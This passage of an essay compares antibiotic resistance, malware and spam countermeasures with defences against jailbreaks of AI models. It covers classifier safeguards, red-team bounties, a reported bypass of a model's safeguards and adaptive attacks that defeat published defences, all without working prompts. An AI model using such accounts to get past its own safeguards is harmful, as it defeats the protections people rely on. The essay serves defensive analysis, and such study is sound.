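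New drugs are also only one way to reduce deaths. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that a regular supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose outer membrane keeps many antibiotics out, could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. Better care and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths. The larger figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance and assumes that health care in poorer countries improves very quickly, so the real difference is smaller. Still, many people die because they can't get an ordinary antibiotic, and a policy that reduced use everywhere would hurt them.

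### Harm to useful bacteria

Antibiotics also harm patients by killing useful bacteria. Gut bacteria help keep *Clostridioides difficile* under control, and when an antibiotic destroys them, *C. difficile* can multiply and cause severe, sometimes fatal diarrhoea. In 2019, the CDC estimated that there were 223,900 cases among American hospital patients and 12,800 deaths in a year. The agency doesn't classify these infections as resistant, but it includes them in its reports on resistance because their spread is closely linked to antibiotic use.

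A broad-spectrum antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, much as a malware signature with high coverage detects many variants. A doctor who doesn't yet know what is causing an infection can use one and will probably kill the bacteria responsible, but it will also kill more useful bacteria than the right narrow-spectrum drug would. Rapid tests would help doctors choose, but clinics in poorer countries often lack the laboratories and trained staff to run them, as CIDRAP reports.

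### Using antibiotics less

Hospitals try to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use through *stewardship*, such as requiring a specialist's approval for certain drugs or reviewing each prescription after a couple of days. Davey and colleagues (2017) combined randomised trials of such measures in a Cochrane review. The measures shortened treatment by about two days, from an average of 11 days, and the death rate was 11% both with and without them. This is strong evidence that hospitals can use fewer antibiotics without endangering patients.

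The evidence that stewardship reduces resistance is weaker. Baur and colleagues (2017) pooled 32 studies and found that after hospitals introduced stewardship, infections and carriage with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by 51%, and *C. difficile* infections fell by 32%. But many of the studies compared the same hospital before and after the programme began. A hospital may start a programme when resistance is unusually high, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway, or it may improve hygiene at the same time.

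When antibiotic use falls, how much resistance declines depends partly on its fitness cost, meaning how much more slowly resistant bacteria multiply than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. If 90% of a population is resistant and the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria shrinks by 1% per generation, the resistant share will fall to 10% in about 440 generations. If the ratio shrinks by only 0.1% per generation, this will take about 4,400 generations.

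Some resistant bacteria later acquire mutations that remove the disadvantage of being resistant. Witzany and colleagues point out that resistance can also persist because its gene sits next to another useful one. If doctors stop using one drug but continue with another, and the same plasmid protects against both, they will keep selecting for resistance to the first drug.

Results in whole countries have differed accordingly. In Finland, doctors reduced their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and Seppälä and colleagues (1997) found that resistance among the bacteria that cause strep throat fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. In Britain, prescriptions of sulphonamides, another group of antibiotics, fell by 97% during the 1990s, but Enne and colleagues (2001) found resistance in 46% of *E. coli* samples at a London hospital in 1999, compared with 40% in 1991. Neither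 case was a controlled experiment, but the British one shows that defenders can't count on an old drug becoming effective again if they use it less.

### Rotating and combining drugs

Some intensive care units rotate their antibiotics, in the hope that resistance to one will decline while they use another. Van Duijn and colleagues (2018) compared rotation with mixing in eight European units. During rotation periods, the units changed the preferred drug every six weeks. During mixing periods, they changed it with each new patient, so they were always using several drugs at once. On average, 23% of patients carried resistant Gram-negative bacteria during rotation and 22% during mixing. Rotation had no advantage over mixing, though the trial did not include a randomised group with neither policy.

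Giving one patient two drugs at once has a stronger theoretical basis. Suppose an infection contains 10¹⁰ bacteria, and one in 10⁸ is resistant to each drug:

- About 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 bacteria are resistant to drug A, and about 100 are resistant to drug B.
- If the mutations are independent, the expected number resistant to both is 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶.

Only about one infection in a million would then contain a bacterium that can survive both drugs. But if the doctor starts with drug A alone, the 100 resistant bacteria survive, and if they grow back to 10¹⁰, about 100 of the new population will also be resistant to drug B. Switching to B then leaves those 100 alive, so the treatment can fail even though giving both drugs together from the start would almost certainly have worked.

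The same multiplication makes independent layers effective in Lohn's model of computer security, and it has the same weakness there. Some bacteria have pumps that expel several drugs. If one bacterium in 10⁹ has a pump that removes both A and B, the infection contains about ten bacteria that can survive the combination, ten million times as many as the calculation predicted. The combination also protects less if one drug doesn't reach part of the infection, or if the patient caught a strain already resistant to one of them.

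Tuberculosis comes close to meeting the assumptions. The bacteria that cause it become resistant through their own mutations, not by exchanging plasmids, and a diseased lung can contain enormous numbers of these bacteria. In a British trial published in 1950, resistance to streptomycin developed in about two-thirds of the patients given streptomycin alone, but in about a tenth of those also given a second drug. Combination therapy has been standard for tuberculosis ever since.

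Trials of antibiotic combinations for other bacterial infections have been disappointing. Paul and colleagues (2014) reviewed trials in patients with sepsis that compared one antibiotic with a combination of two. The second drug didn't reduce deaths or the development of resistance, and it caused more kidney damage. Siedentop and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of infections and found too little evidence to establish whether combinations increase or decrease resistance. Plasmids may explain part of the difference from tuberculosis, because they can transfer resistance to both drugs at once. Two drugs also put selection pressure on more of the patient's other bacteria.

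### Preventing infections with vaccines

A vaccine reduces resistance by preventing infections that would have been resistant and by reducing antibiotic use, since people who don't get ill don't need antibiotics. It also acts when there are few bacteria, so it is less likely that any of them can evade the immune response. If one in 10⁸ bacteria can evade it, the expected number that can is 10⁻⁵ when 1,000 bacteria enter the body, and 100 in an established infection of 10¹⁰.

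Good trial evidence shows that vaccination reduces disease from resistant strains of the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Klugman and colleagues (2003) gave nearly 40,000 South African children either a pneumococcal vaccine or a placebo. Severe disease from penicillin-resistant strains was 67% less common in the vaccinated group. Worldwide, pneumococcal deaths attributable to resistance in children under five fell from 158,000 in 1990 to 35,100 in 2021, according to Naghavi and colleagues. Vaccination spread during this period, but so did clean water and better health care, so the vaccine can't account for all of the decline. Among people aged five and older, these deaths rose from 100,000 to 120,000.

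Vaccines can also create selection pressure. The pneumococcus has about 100 types, which differ in their outer coating, and the first vaccine for widespread use in children covered seven. After the United States introduced it in 2000, a type it did not cover, 19A, became more common. 19A was often resistant to antibiotics, and a vaccine that covered it followed in 2010. The makers had to respond to the change, but only after ten years, and the first vaccine prevented a great deal of disease in the meantime.

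### How COVID-19 variants escaped antibody treatments

The antibody treatments for COVID-19 lasted a much shorter time. Each consisted of one or two laboratory-made antibodies that attach to the virus's spike protein and stop it from entering cells. Almagro, Mellado-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Therapeutic Antibodies*, followed them until August 2022, and notices from the US drug regulator, the FDA, complete the record:

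| Treatment | US emergency authorisation | End of general use in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab | November 2020 | April 2021 |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 |
| Bamlanivimab and etesevimab | February 2021 | January 2022 |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Tixagevimab and cilgavimab | December 2021 | January 2023 |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 |

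None of the six lasted more than 14 months. The combination of casirivimab and imdevimab shows the strength and limits of using two countermeasures at once. Its developers chose antibodies that attach to different parts of the spike, so that a mutation affecting one would probably leave the other working. The combination remained effective against the earlier variants, but Omicron, which appeared in November 2021, had about 30 changes in its spike and largely escaped both antibodies.

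Other developers looked for a part of the spike that was unlikely to change. Sotrovimab came from a person who had caught the related SARS virus in 2003, and it attached to a region that the two viruses shared. It still worked against the first form of Omicron but was much weaker against the next, BA.2. In August 2022, Almagro and colleagues judged that bebtelovimab was the only authorised antibody still effective against every major variant, and suggested that it attached to a part the virus needed. Three months later, the FDA withdrew its authorisation because newer variants had escaped it too. That part had stayed the same through many changes to the virus, but the virus did not depend on it. Similarly, the AI-written programs in Hortea and colleagues' study had kept names and headers that an attacker could remove.

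Sparing use would probably not have kept these treatments effective. Relatively few people received them, while billions had immunity from infection or vaccination, which put much more pressure on the virus to change. Rationing a countermeasure preserves it only if its use is an important source of the selection pressure.

### How far the comparison with computing holds

Combining defences works much better against bacteria than against attackers who can practise on each defence alone. Bacterial mutations arise whether or not they would help against a drug, and a bacterium gets no benefit from resisting only some of the drugs in a combination. A human attacker can defeat one defence at a time and keep what worked, as the learning attackers in Lohn's model do.

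Fitness costs are also less reliable in computing. Repacked malware usually works as well as the original, so attackers usually lose nothing by keeping the change after a defender retires the signature that prompted it. They can also store an old program for years and reuse it unchanged. Bacteria that have lost a resistance gene have to acquire it again, though a few bacteria that still carry it often remain in the population.

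The case for sparing use does not apply to software patches. A patch removes a flaw from the computer that installs it, and remains just as effective as more people install it. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, but that is a reason for everyone else to install it sooner. An organisation that held patches back to preserve their effectiveness would only leave its own computers open to attack.

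Detection rules are more like antibiotics, because attackers who run into a rule often enough can work out what it recognises and change that part of their attack. A company can slow this by keeping the rule on its own servers, where attackers can't inspect it directly. A hospital slows resistance by giving antibiotics to fewer patients, but the company doesn't have to protect fewer people.

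## Training defences on variants that attackers have not yet used

Hiding a detection rule only delays attackers. To get ahead of them, a company can have an AI model generate the variants they would probably try next and train its defence on those in advance. The method has four steps:

1. The defender collects a few attacks that someone has used or that its own testers have found.
2. A language model writes many relatives of each attack.
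3. The defender trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into kinds such as harmful and harmless, on these relatives and on a large number of harmless requests.
4. The defender tests the classifier on attacks kept out of the training, to measure its coverage, and on ordinary traffic, to see how many harmless requests it blocks.

If the test attacks come from the same generator as the training examples, a classifier may score well only because it has learned patterns specific to that generator.

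### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues (2024) called this method *rapid response* and tested it on six known jailbreak strategies. The best of the five defences they compared retrained a classifier that checks each request before the model answers it. After training on one example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions of the strategies more than 15-fold. If 24% of attacks had succeeded before, less than 0.1% and 1.6% respectively would still succeed.

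Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of all test attacks succeeded. When they also made up to 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The quality of the generating model mattered less. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and some models in between did worse than smaller ones. A defender can therefore get most of the benefit without the best available model.

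The retrained classifier refused only modestly more harmless requests. But every test attack used one of the six strategies or an altered version of one, so the experiment shows little about how the defence would handle a new strategy. *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can also feed misleading examples to a defence that learns from their attacks.

### Learning from written rules

Rapid response can begin only after someone has seen an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that starts from written rules instead. These rules, called a "constitution", list permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the researchers translate, rephrase and disguise them to produce more. They then train one classifier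 to check what the user asks and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic, where most of the team worked, offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded model to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody submitted a method that produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the guarded model, a prototype, also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to offer to the public.

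Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, adding many more examples of harmless content and using smaller models as classifiers. They tested it on prepared jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A more important weakness is that the attacks were prepared in advance, while a real attacker would keep adjusting an attack until it worked.

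For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a system of this practical kind. The attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning methods that drew answers to at least six of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

The researchers then redesigned the system in three stages. First, they used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which makes disguises easier to spot but takes 50% more compute. Next, they added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute per request, so the pair uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. The smaller classifier accounts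 for more than three quarters of the pair's compute.

In the last stage, the researchers replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the computation needed should fall from 0.43 to about 0.055, or roughly eightfold. They measured a reduction of about that size.

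| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system adds much less computation than the first, and this finding is well supported. If the first system added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the last one adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last system received far fewer attempts. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If each query has the same small chance of success, testers would find one or none about 12%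 of the time by luck. Testers in the bounty programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found such methods against the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore didn't come from the redesign. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

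### What happened when the classifiers covered more subjects

These refusal rates are for classifiers limited to weapons that could cause mass casualties. In June 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model, Fable 5, with classifiers that also covered hacking and almost all of biology. A flagged request goes to a weaker model instead. Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, since a session can contain many requests. A user who sends 20 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of triggering a classifier, has about a 1% chance of having at least one blocked.

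Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Someone who narrowly evades a classifier therefore usually reaches only harmless material. In effect, the company set a very low blocking threshold because it considered a missed attack much worse than a blocked harmless question.

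Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also wrongly flagged more coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not publish how many.

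The episode resembles the one-at-a-time cycle, since one reported bypass led to one new countermeasure and a new burden on legitimate users. The security benefit may have been small. In one case Amazon's method had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but other researchers with access to it could repeat this test.

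Anthropic and several partners have since begun to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks, similar to the way defenders rank software flaws. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would probably have scored low on the first criterion. A company could respond to such a jailbreak more slowly and use the extra time to reduce false positives.

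Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. False positives can also fall when a classifier is refined, as they did in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. The number of biology requests sent to the weaker model then fell by about 85%. Most people with questions about symptoms or laboratory results benefited, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still of little use to professional biologists.

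In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, even though the company had widened the safety margin for hacking. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity. The safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model, so users with harmless requests bore part of the burden of greater capability.

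According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, false positives also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. This makes each attempt more expensive for an attacker, but a user whose harmless request is blocked pays too. The company limits these charges to the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest.

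### AI-altered proteins and DNA orders

Training or testing on generated variants is also useful when waiting for the first attack would be too dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins or come from certain pathogens. This software traditionally looks for similarity to known sequences, so it could miss a protein that has the same function as a known one but a very different sequence, much as a byte signature misses rewritten malware.

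In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins. When they ran the sequences through screening software, it missed thousands of them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function.

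A miss rate of 3% would be serious for a spam filter, because a spammer can send a million messages and see which ones arrive. Someone ordering DNA has far fewer chances, because each order costs money and the company can check the customer's identity and report a suspicious request. The researchers also restricted access to the sequences and some of the code, which makes it harder for an attacker to practise against the updated tools.

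The 97% figure also depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with laboratory results, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. This result is encouraging but applies to the design tools of the time. Better tools could produce working proteins that differ more from the originals, and developers would then have to test the screening software again.

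This work, which Microsoft calls the Paraphrase Project, produced its first technical report in October 2023, almost two years before the results appeared in *Science*. The defenders could take that long because they had found the weakness themselves. If they had learned of it from an attack, they would have had to repair the tools while the attacker was exploiting the weakness.

### Why trained Go programs kept losing

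A defence can do very well against the variants it has trained on and still fail against similar ones it hasn't. The board game Go provides a clear example. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but in 2022 researchers discovered that a fairly weak opponent could beat them by getting them to misjudge groups of stones arranged in a ring. Amateurs can learn to carry out this "cyclic attack" and to defend against it.

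In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of protecting KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. They trained a new opponent against each protected version and let it play as many practice games as it needed.

KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training, and the program no longer lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the protected program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took only 8% as much computing as the defence had, and the attacker's strategy changed only slightly. The added positions had made up well under 1% of the training games, so the program may have seen too few of them.

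The second defence addressed this possibility by training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. About 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker. The final defender beat nearly all of the earlier attackers when it had a little time to calculate. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of their games. The third defence replaced the program's basic design with a different kind of neural network, and an attacker trained against it won 78% of the time.

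Nearly all of these new attacks were forms of the cyclic attack. They differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. The program had trained on thousands of variants and learned to handle many of them, but it had not learned what they had in common, so other forms of the attack could still beat it.

Surprisingly, training the attackers in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them, and the defender's task took less computing in every round. Unlike a defender who writes a signature for every malware variant, this one had the resources to respond each time, but it lost because the attacker could always move last.

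Newer work on language models has found the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

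Real attackers may have a harder time than those in the Go experiments, who could play against a frozen copy of the program indefinitely. A company that offers an AI model over the internet can notice repeated attempts, close the account, charge for blocked requests and change the classifier while the attempts continue. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning while an attacker practises against them. None of these measures helps once attackers have downloaded a model and can practise in private.

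### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

A defender may also have to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs to resist attacks. This trade-off between robustness and accuracy concerns which clues the detector learns to use, not where the defender sets the blocking threshold.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved this for a simple case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Suppose a detector can use one reliable clue that attackers can't change, which is right with probability *p*. It can also use a large number of weak clues, such as the choice of words, which together are almost always right but which an attacker can reverse. If a detector is right on a share 1 − δ of ordinary items, then after an attacker has reversed the weak clues it is right on at most:

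*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × δ

If the reliable clue is right 95% of the time, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 19. A detector with 99% accuracy on ordinary items then has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. A detector that uses only the reliable clue is right 95% of the time in both situations. To do better than that on ordinary items, it has to let the weak clues overrule the reliable one, which an attacker can exploit.

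An error rate of 5% would be far too high for most services, so companies have a strong reason to use the weak clues. But the trade-off between robustness and accuracy depends on which clues are available, and a detector that finds a better one can improve both. Cunningham and colleagues' second system did this by reading questions and answers together. It refused fewer ordinary requests than the first system, and testers found serious jailbreaks at less than half the rate, though they found only two, so the comparison of jailbreak rates is uncertain.

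Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well against normal opponents and playing well against strange ones, because perfect play would work against both. The Go programs' failures must therefore have had another cause. The researchers suspect that programs which learn by playing against themselves never meet enough different kinds of opponent.

### Whether the next attack is harder to find

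Training on generated variants ends the cycle of fixing attacks one at a time only if each round makes the next successful attack harder to find. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find an attack that works. If each round of training halves the success rate of all remaining attacks, including those nobody has thought of, the attacker needs about 100,000 attempts after ten rounds, and most would give up. If training stops only the attacks the defender has seen and their close variants, and the attacker can easily switch to a different kind of attack, finding the next one that works still takes about 100 attempts.

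Even then, a faster response helps. If attackers find a new method every 30 days and the defender needs three days to block it, the system is vulnerable 10% of the time. Cutting the response time to three hours reduces this to about 0.4%. But the defender has to keep responding indefinitely, and each new classifier may add false positives.

The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. In the Go study, when the defender examined only a few hundred positions per move, a new attacker learned to beat it after nine rounds of training sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unprotected program. When the defender examined 4,096 positions, the new attacker won just 4% of its games. A different attacker, which had taken part in all nine rounds, still won 42% when the defender examined over 65,000. The training therefore made some attacks much harder to find, but not all. The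 falling rate of serious jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers is more encouraging, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

A defender can measure whether training covers unused variants by hiring new testers after each round, giving them the current system and recording how long they need to break it. If the time keeps rising, the training is covering attacks nobody has tried yet. If it stays the same while the defender blocks every previous attack, the defender is only responding to each new attack faster. Blocking rates for known attacks, such as Anthropic's 99% for the method Amazon reported, can't distinguish these cases.

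The value of rapid response also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the defender can notice the first few and fix the weakness before the attacker has finished. If a single answer can cause serious harm, even a response within three hours comes too late.

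## Acting on what all the variants depend on

Defenders who block attacks one at a time will always have another to block, however quickly they work. They can sometimes avoid this by acting on something every variant needs. For example, they can cut off a shared resource, such as the banks that process spammers' sales, or remove the kind of flaw the attacks exploit. Both take longer than writing a rule to block one variant, and the people who would have to do the work often aren't the ones who suffer from the attacks.

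### How little each spam message earns

In 2008 the Storm botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent each recipient a slightly different message to get past spam filters. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm and changed the links in some of its spam, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copies recorded attempted purchases but took no money.

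Almost 350 million messages for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or one per 12 million messages and about $8 of sales per million. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the Storm botnet and estimated that all of its pharmacy spam would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. They warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. With only 28 purchases, chance could have made the measured rate much too high or too low.

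Spammers typically advertised for a shop in return for up to half of each sale, so a spammer would have earned at most $4 per million messages from Storm's pharmacy spam. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost nearly $80. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were sending this spam for themselves. If so, a moderate rise in costs might have stopped it.

Spam costs everyone else far more than it earns spammers and their merchants. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that American firms and consumers lost almost $20 billion a year to it, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 lost for every dollar of revenue. This ratio understates the gap because it compares American losses with worldwide revenue, and revenue is larger than profit.

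But the estimate of losses depends heavily on the value of users' time. According to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, Rao and Reiley put the direct cost to users at $14 billion to $18 billion. If 200 million Americans each lost half a minute a day, and their time was worth $25 an hour, the cost would be about $15 billion a year. Halving the time lost would reduce the ratio of losses to spammers' revenue from about 100 to roughly 60, still very high. The revenue figure is uncertain too, because it relies on a few studies by researchers who infiltrated spammers' operations.

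Rao and Reiley argue that many campaigns would stop being profitable if defenders raised merchants' costs. They put the cost of sending another million messages at $20 to $50. At $20, a spammer who earns $50 per sale needs one sale per 2.5 million messages to break even. If trouble with the merchant's bank makes half of all purchases fail, the spammer needs twice as many people to try to buy, and rewording the messages wouldn't fix the failed purchases.

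### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the best place to intervene by following spam from the message to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders. For 76 of these orders, their card issuer told them which bank had received the money.

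| Resource | How concentrated it was | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | One provider hosted just over 10% | Available on demand, from $30 a month |
| Banks | Three handled payments for over 95% of the spam | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

Spammers could replace a lost domain within minutes, but a merchant that lost its bank had to find another that accepted risky customers. It could also lose its holdback, the share of revenue that a bank keeps for some months to cover refunds and fines. If a merchant takes in $1 million a month and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days, the merchant could lose about $600,000. Someone trying to close the account needs only to make a test purchase and file a complaint.

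The study covered drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, so its 95% doesn't apply to spam that spreads malware or steals passwords. The researchers also assumed that each shop or sales programme always used the banks they had observed, and found only two exceptions. They placed more orders over the next four months and found that many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

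Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the foreign banks would work quickly, partly because the sales might be legal in the banks' home countries. They proposed instead that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks, as issuers already did with some online gambling. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

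### What happened when merchants lost their accounts

The companies whose products the spammers were copying soon tested the idea by buying goods from the shops and complaining to the card networks, which pressed the banks to act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 sales programmes for drugs and software over two years, using 429 successful orders of their own and records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

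When an account stopped appearing in their purchases, the researchers checked how the programme handled the next order:

| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced drug sellers to change banks but didn't make them more likely to stop taking orders. Software sellers stopped more often, although this was only six of 16 accounts (38%). Some sellers may also have recognised the researchers and refused their orders while still serving other customers.

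The sellers' messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. One programme told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing until it could find a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum later wrote that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because one software maker pursued every programme and every replacement account. The complaints about drugs were less thorough, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable.

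Defenders need to keep getting a merchant's accounts closed because the merchant can open new ones. If each account lasts 30 days and a replacement takes 14, the merchant can't take card payments about a third of the time. Some programmes avoided such gaps by keeping accounts at several banks, which cost them more.

The surviving sellers also tried to keep investigators out. Fourteen drug programmes confirmed orders by telephone at some point, and others demanded identity documents. These checks drove away real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two software programmes kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products. They went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Many drug sellers disguised their business from the card networks. The share of drug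 purchases with the correct category code fell from nearly 90% at first to about 30% in the last two months. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

A test purchase cost the brand owners a few tens of dollars, which is very little for a countermeasure that affects every message a programme's advertisers send. But each company had reason to protect only its own products, even though less spam would have benefited the public as a whole. The countermeasure probably also hurt legitimate online pharmacies, because banks became much more reluctant to open accounts for any online pharmacy.

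Cryptocurrency gave criminals another way to get paid, but their customers didn't always switch to it. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its use of PayPal, vDOS moved to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. This finding doesn't carry over to extortion, because customers can go elsewhere or give up if paying is difficult, while a company whose files ransomware has encrypted has a much stronger reason to work out how to buy Bitcoin.

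Extortionists still have to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. In March 2025 police seized the website of Garantex, a Russian exchange that American authorities accused of laundering ransomware payments. Its customers soon moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which, according to the US Treasury, Garantex employees had created. Defenders would have to pursue exchanges as persistently as the software maker pursued merchant accounts.

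### Botnet takedowns and authenticated mail

Defenders have also attacked the computer networks that send spam. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but within about four months it had nearly returned to its former level. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the control servers of another botnet, Emotet. By November a new version was spreading, partly through computers that a different botnet had infected.

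A temporary interruption can still be worth the effort. If users lose $16 billion a year to spam, and a takedown halves their losses for four months, they save about $2.7 billion. They would save less if filters would have caught most of the missing spam anyway. But companies and police in several countries have to spend months preparing a takedown, and attackers who remain free can rebuild with the same skills and often the same software.

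Google's 2024 sender rules for Gmail make it harder to send mail in someone else's name. A domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, signs each message, and can tell receiving providers to reject messages that fail the checks. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year. Microsoft adopted similar rules for its consumer mail services in 2025.

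Legitimate senders had to reconfigure their systems to authenticate their mail, which is harder for a charity than for a company with its own mail specialists. The checks show which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest, so spammers can buy a domain and authenticate it. They can also send through systems that already have permission to send another company's mail. In 2024 the security company Guardio found spammers abusing a weakness in Proofpoint's mail service to send an average of three million messages a day that passed as mail from companies such as Disney and Nike. Proofpoint could close that route, and receiving providers didn't need a separate rule for each message.

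### Whether AI misuse has a bottleneck

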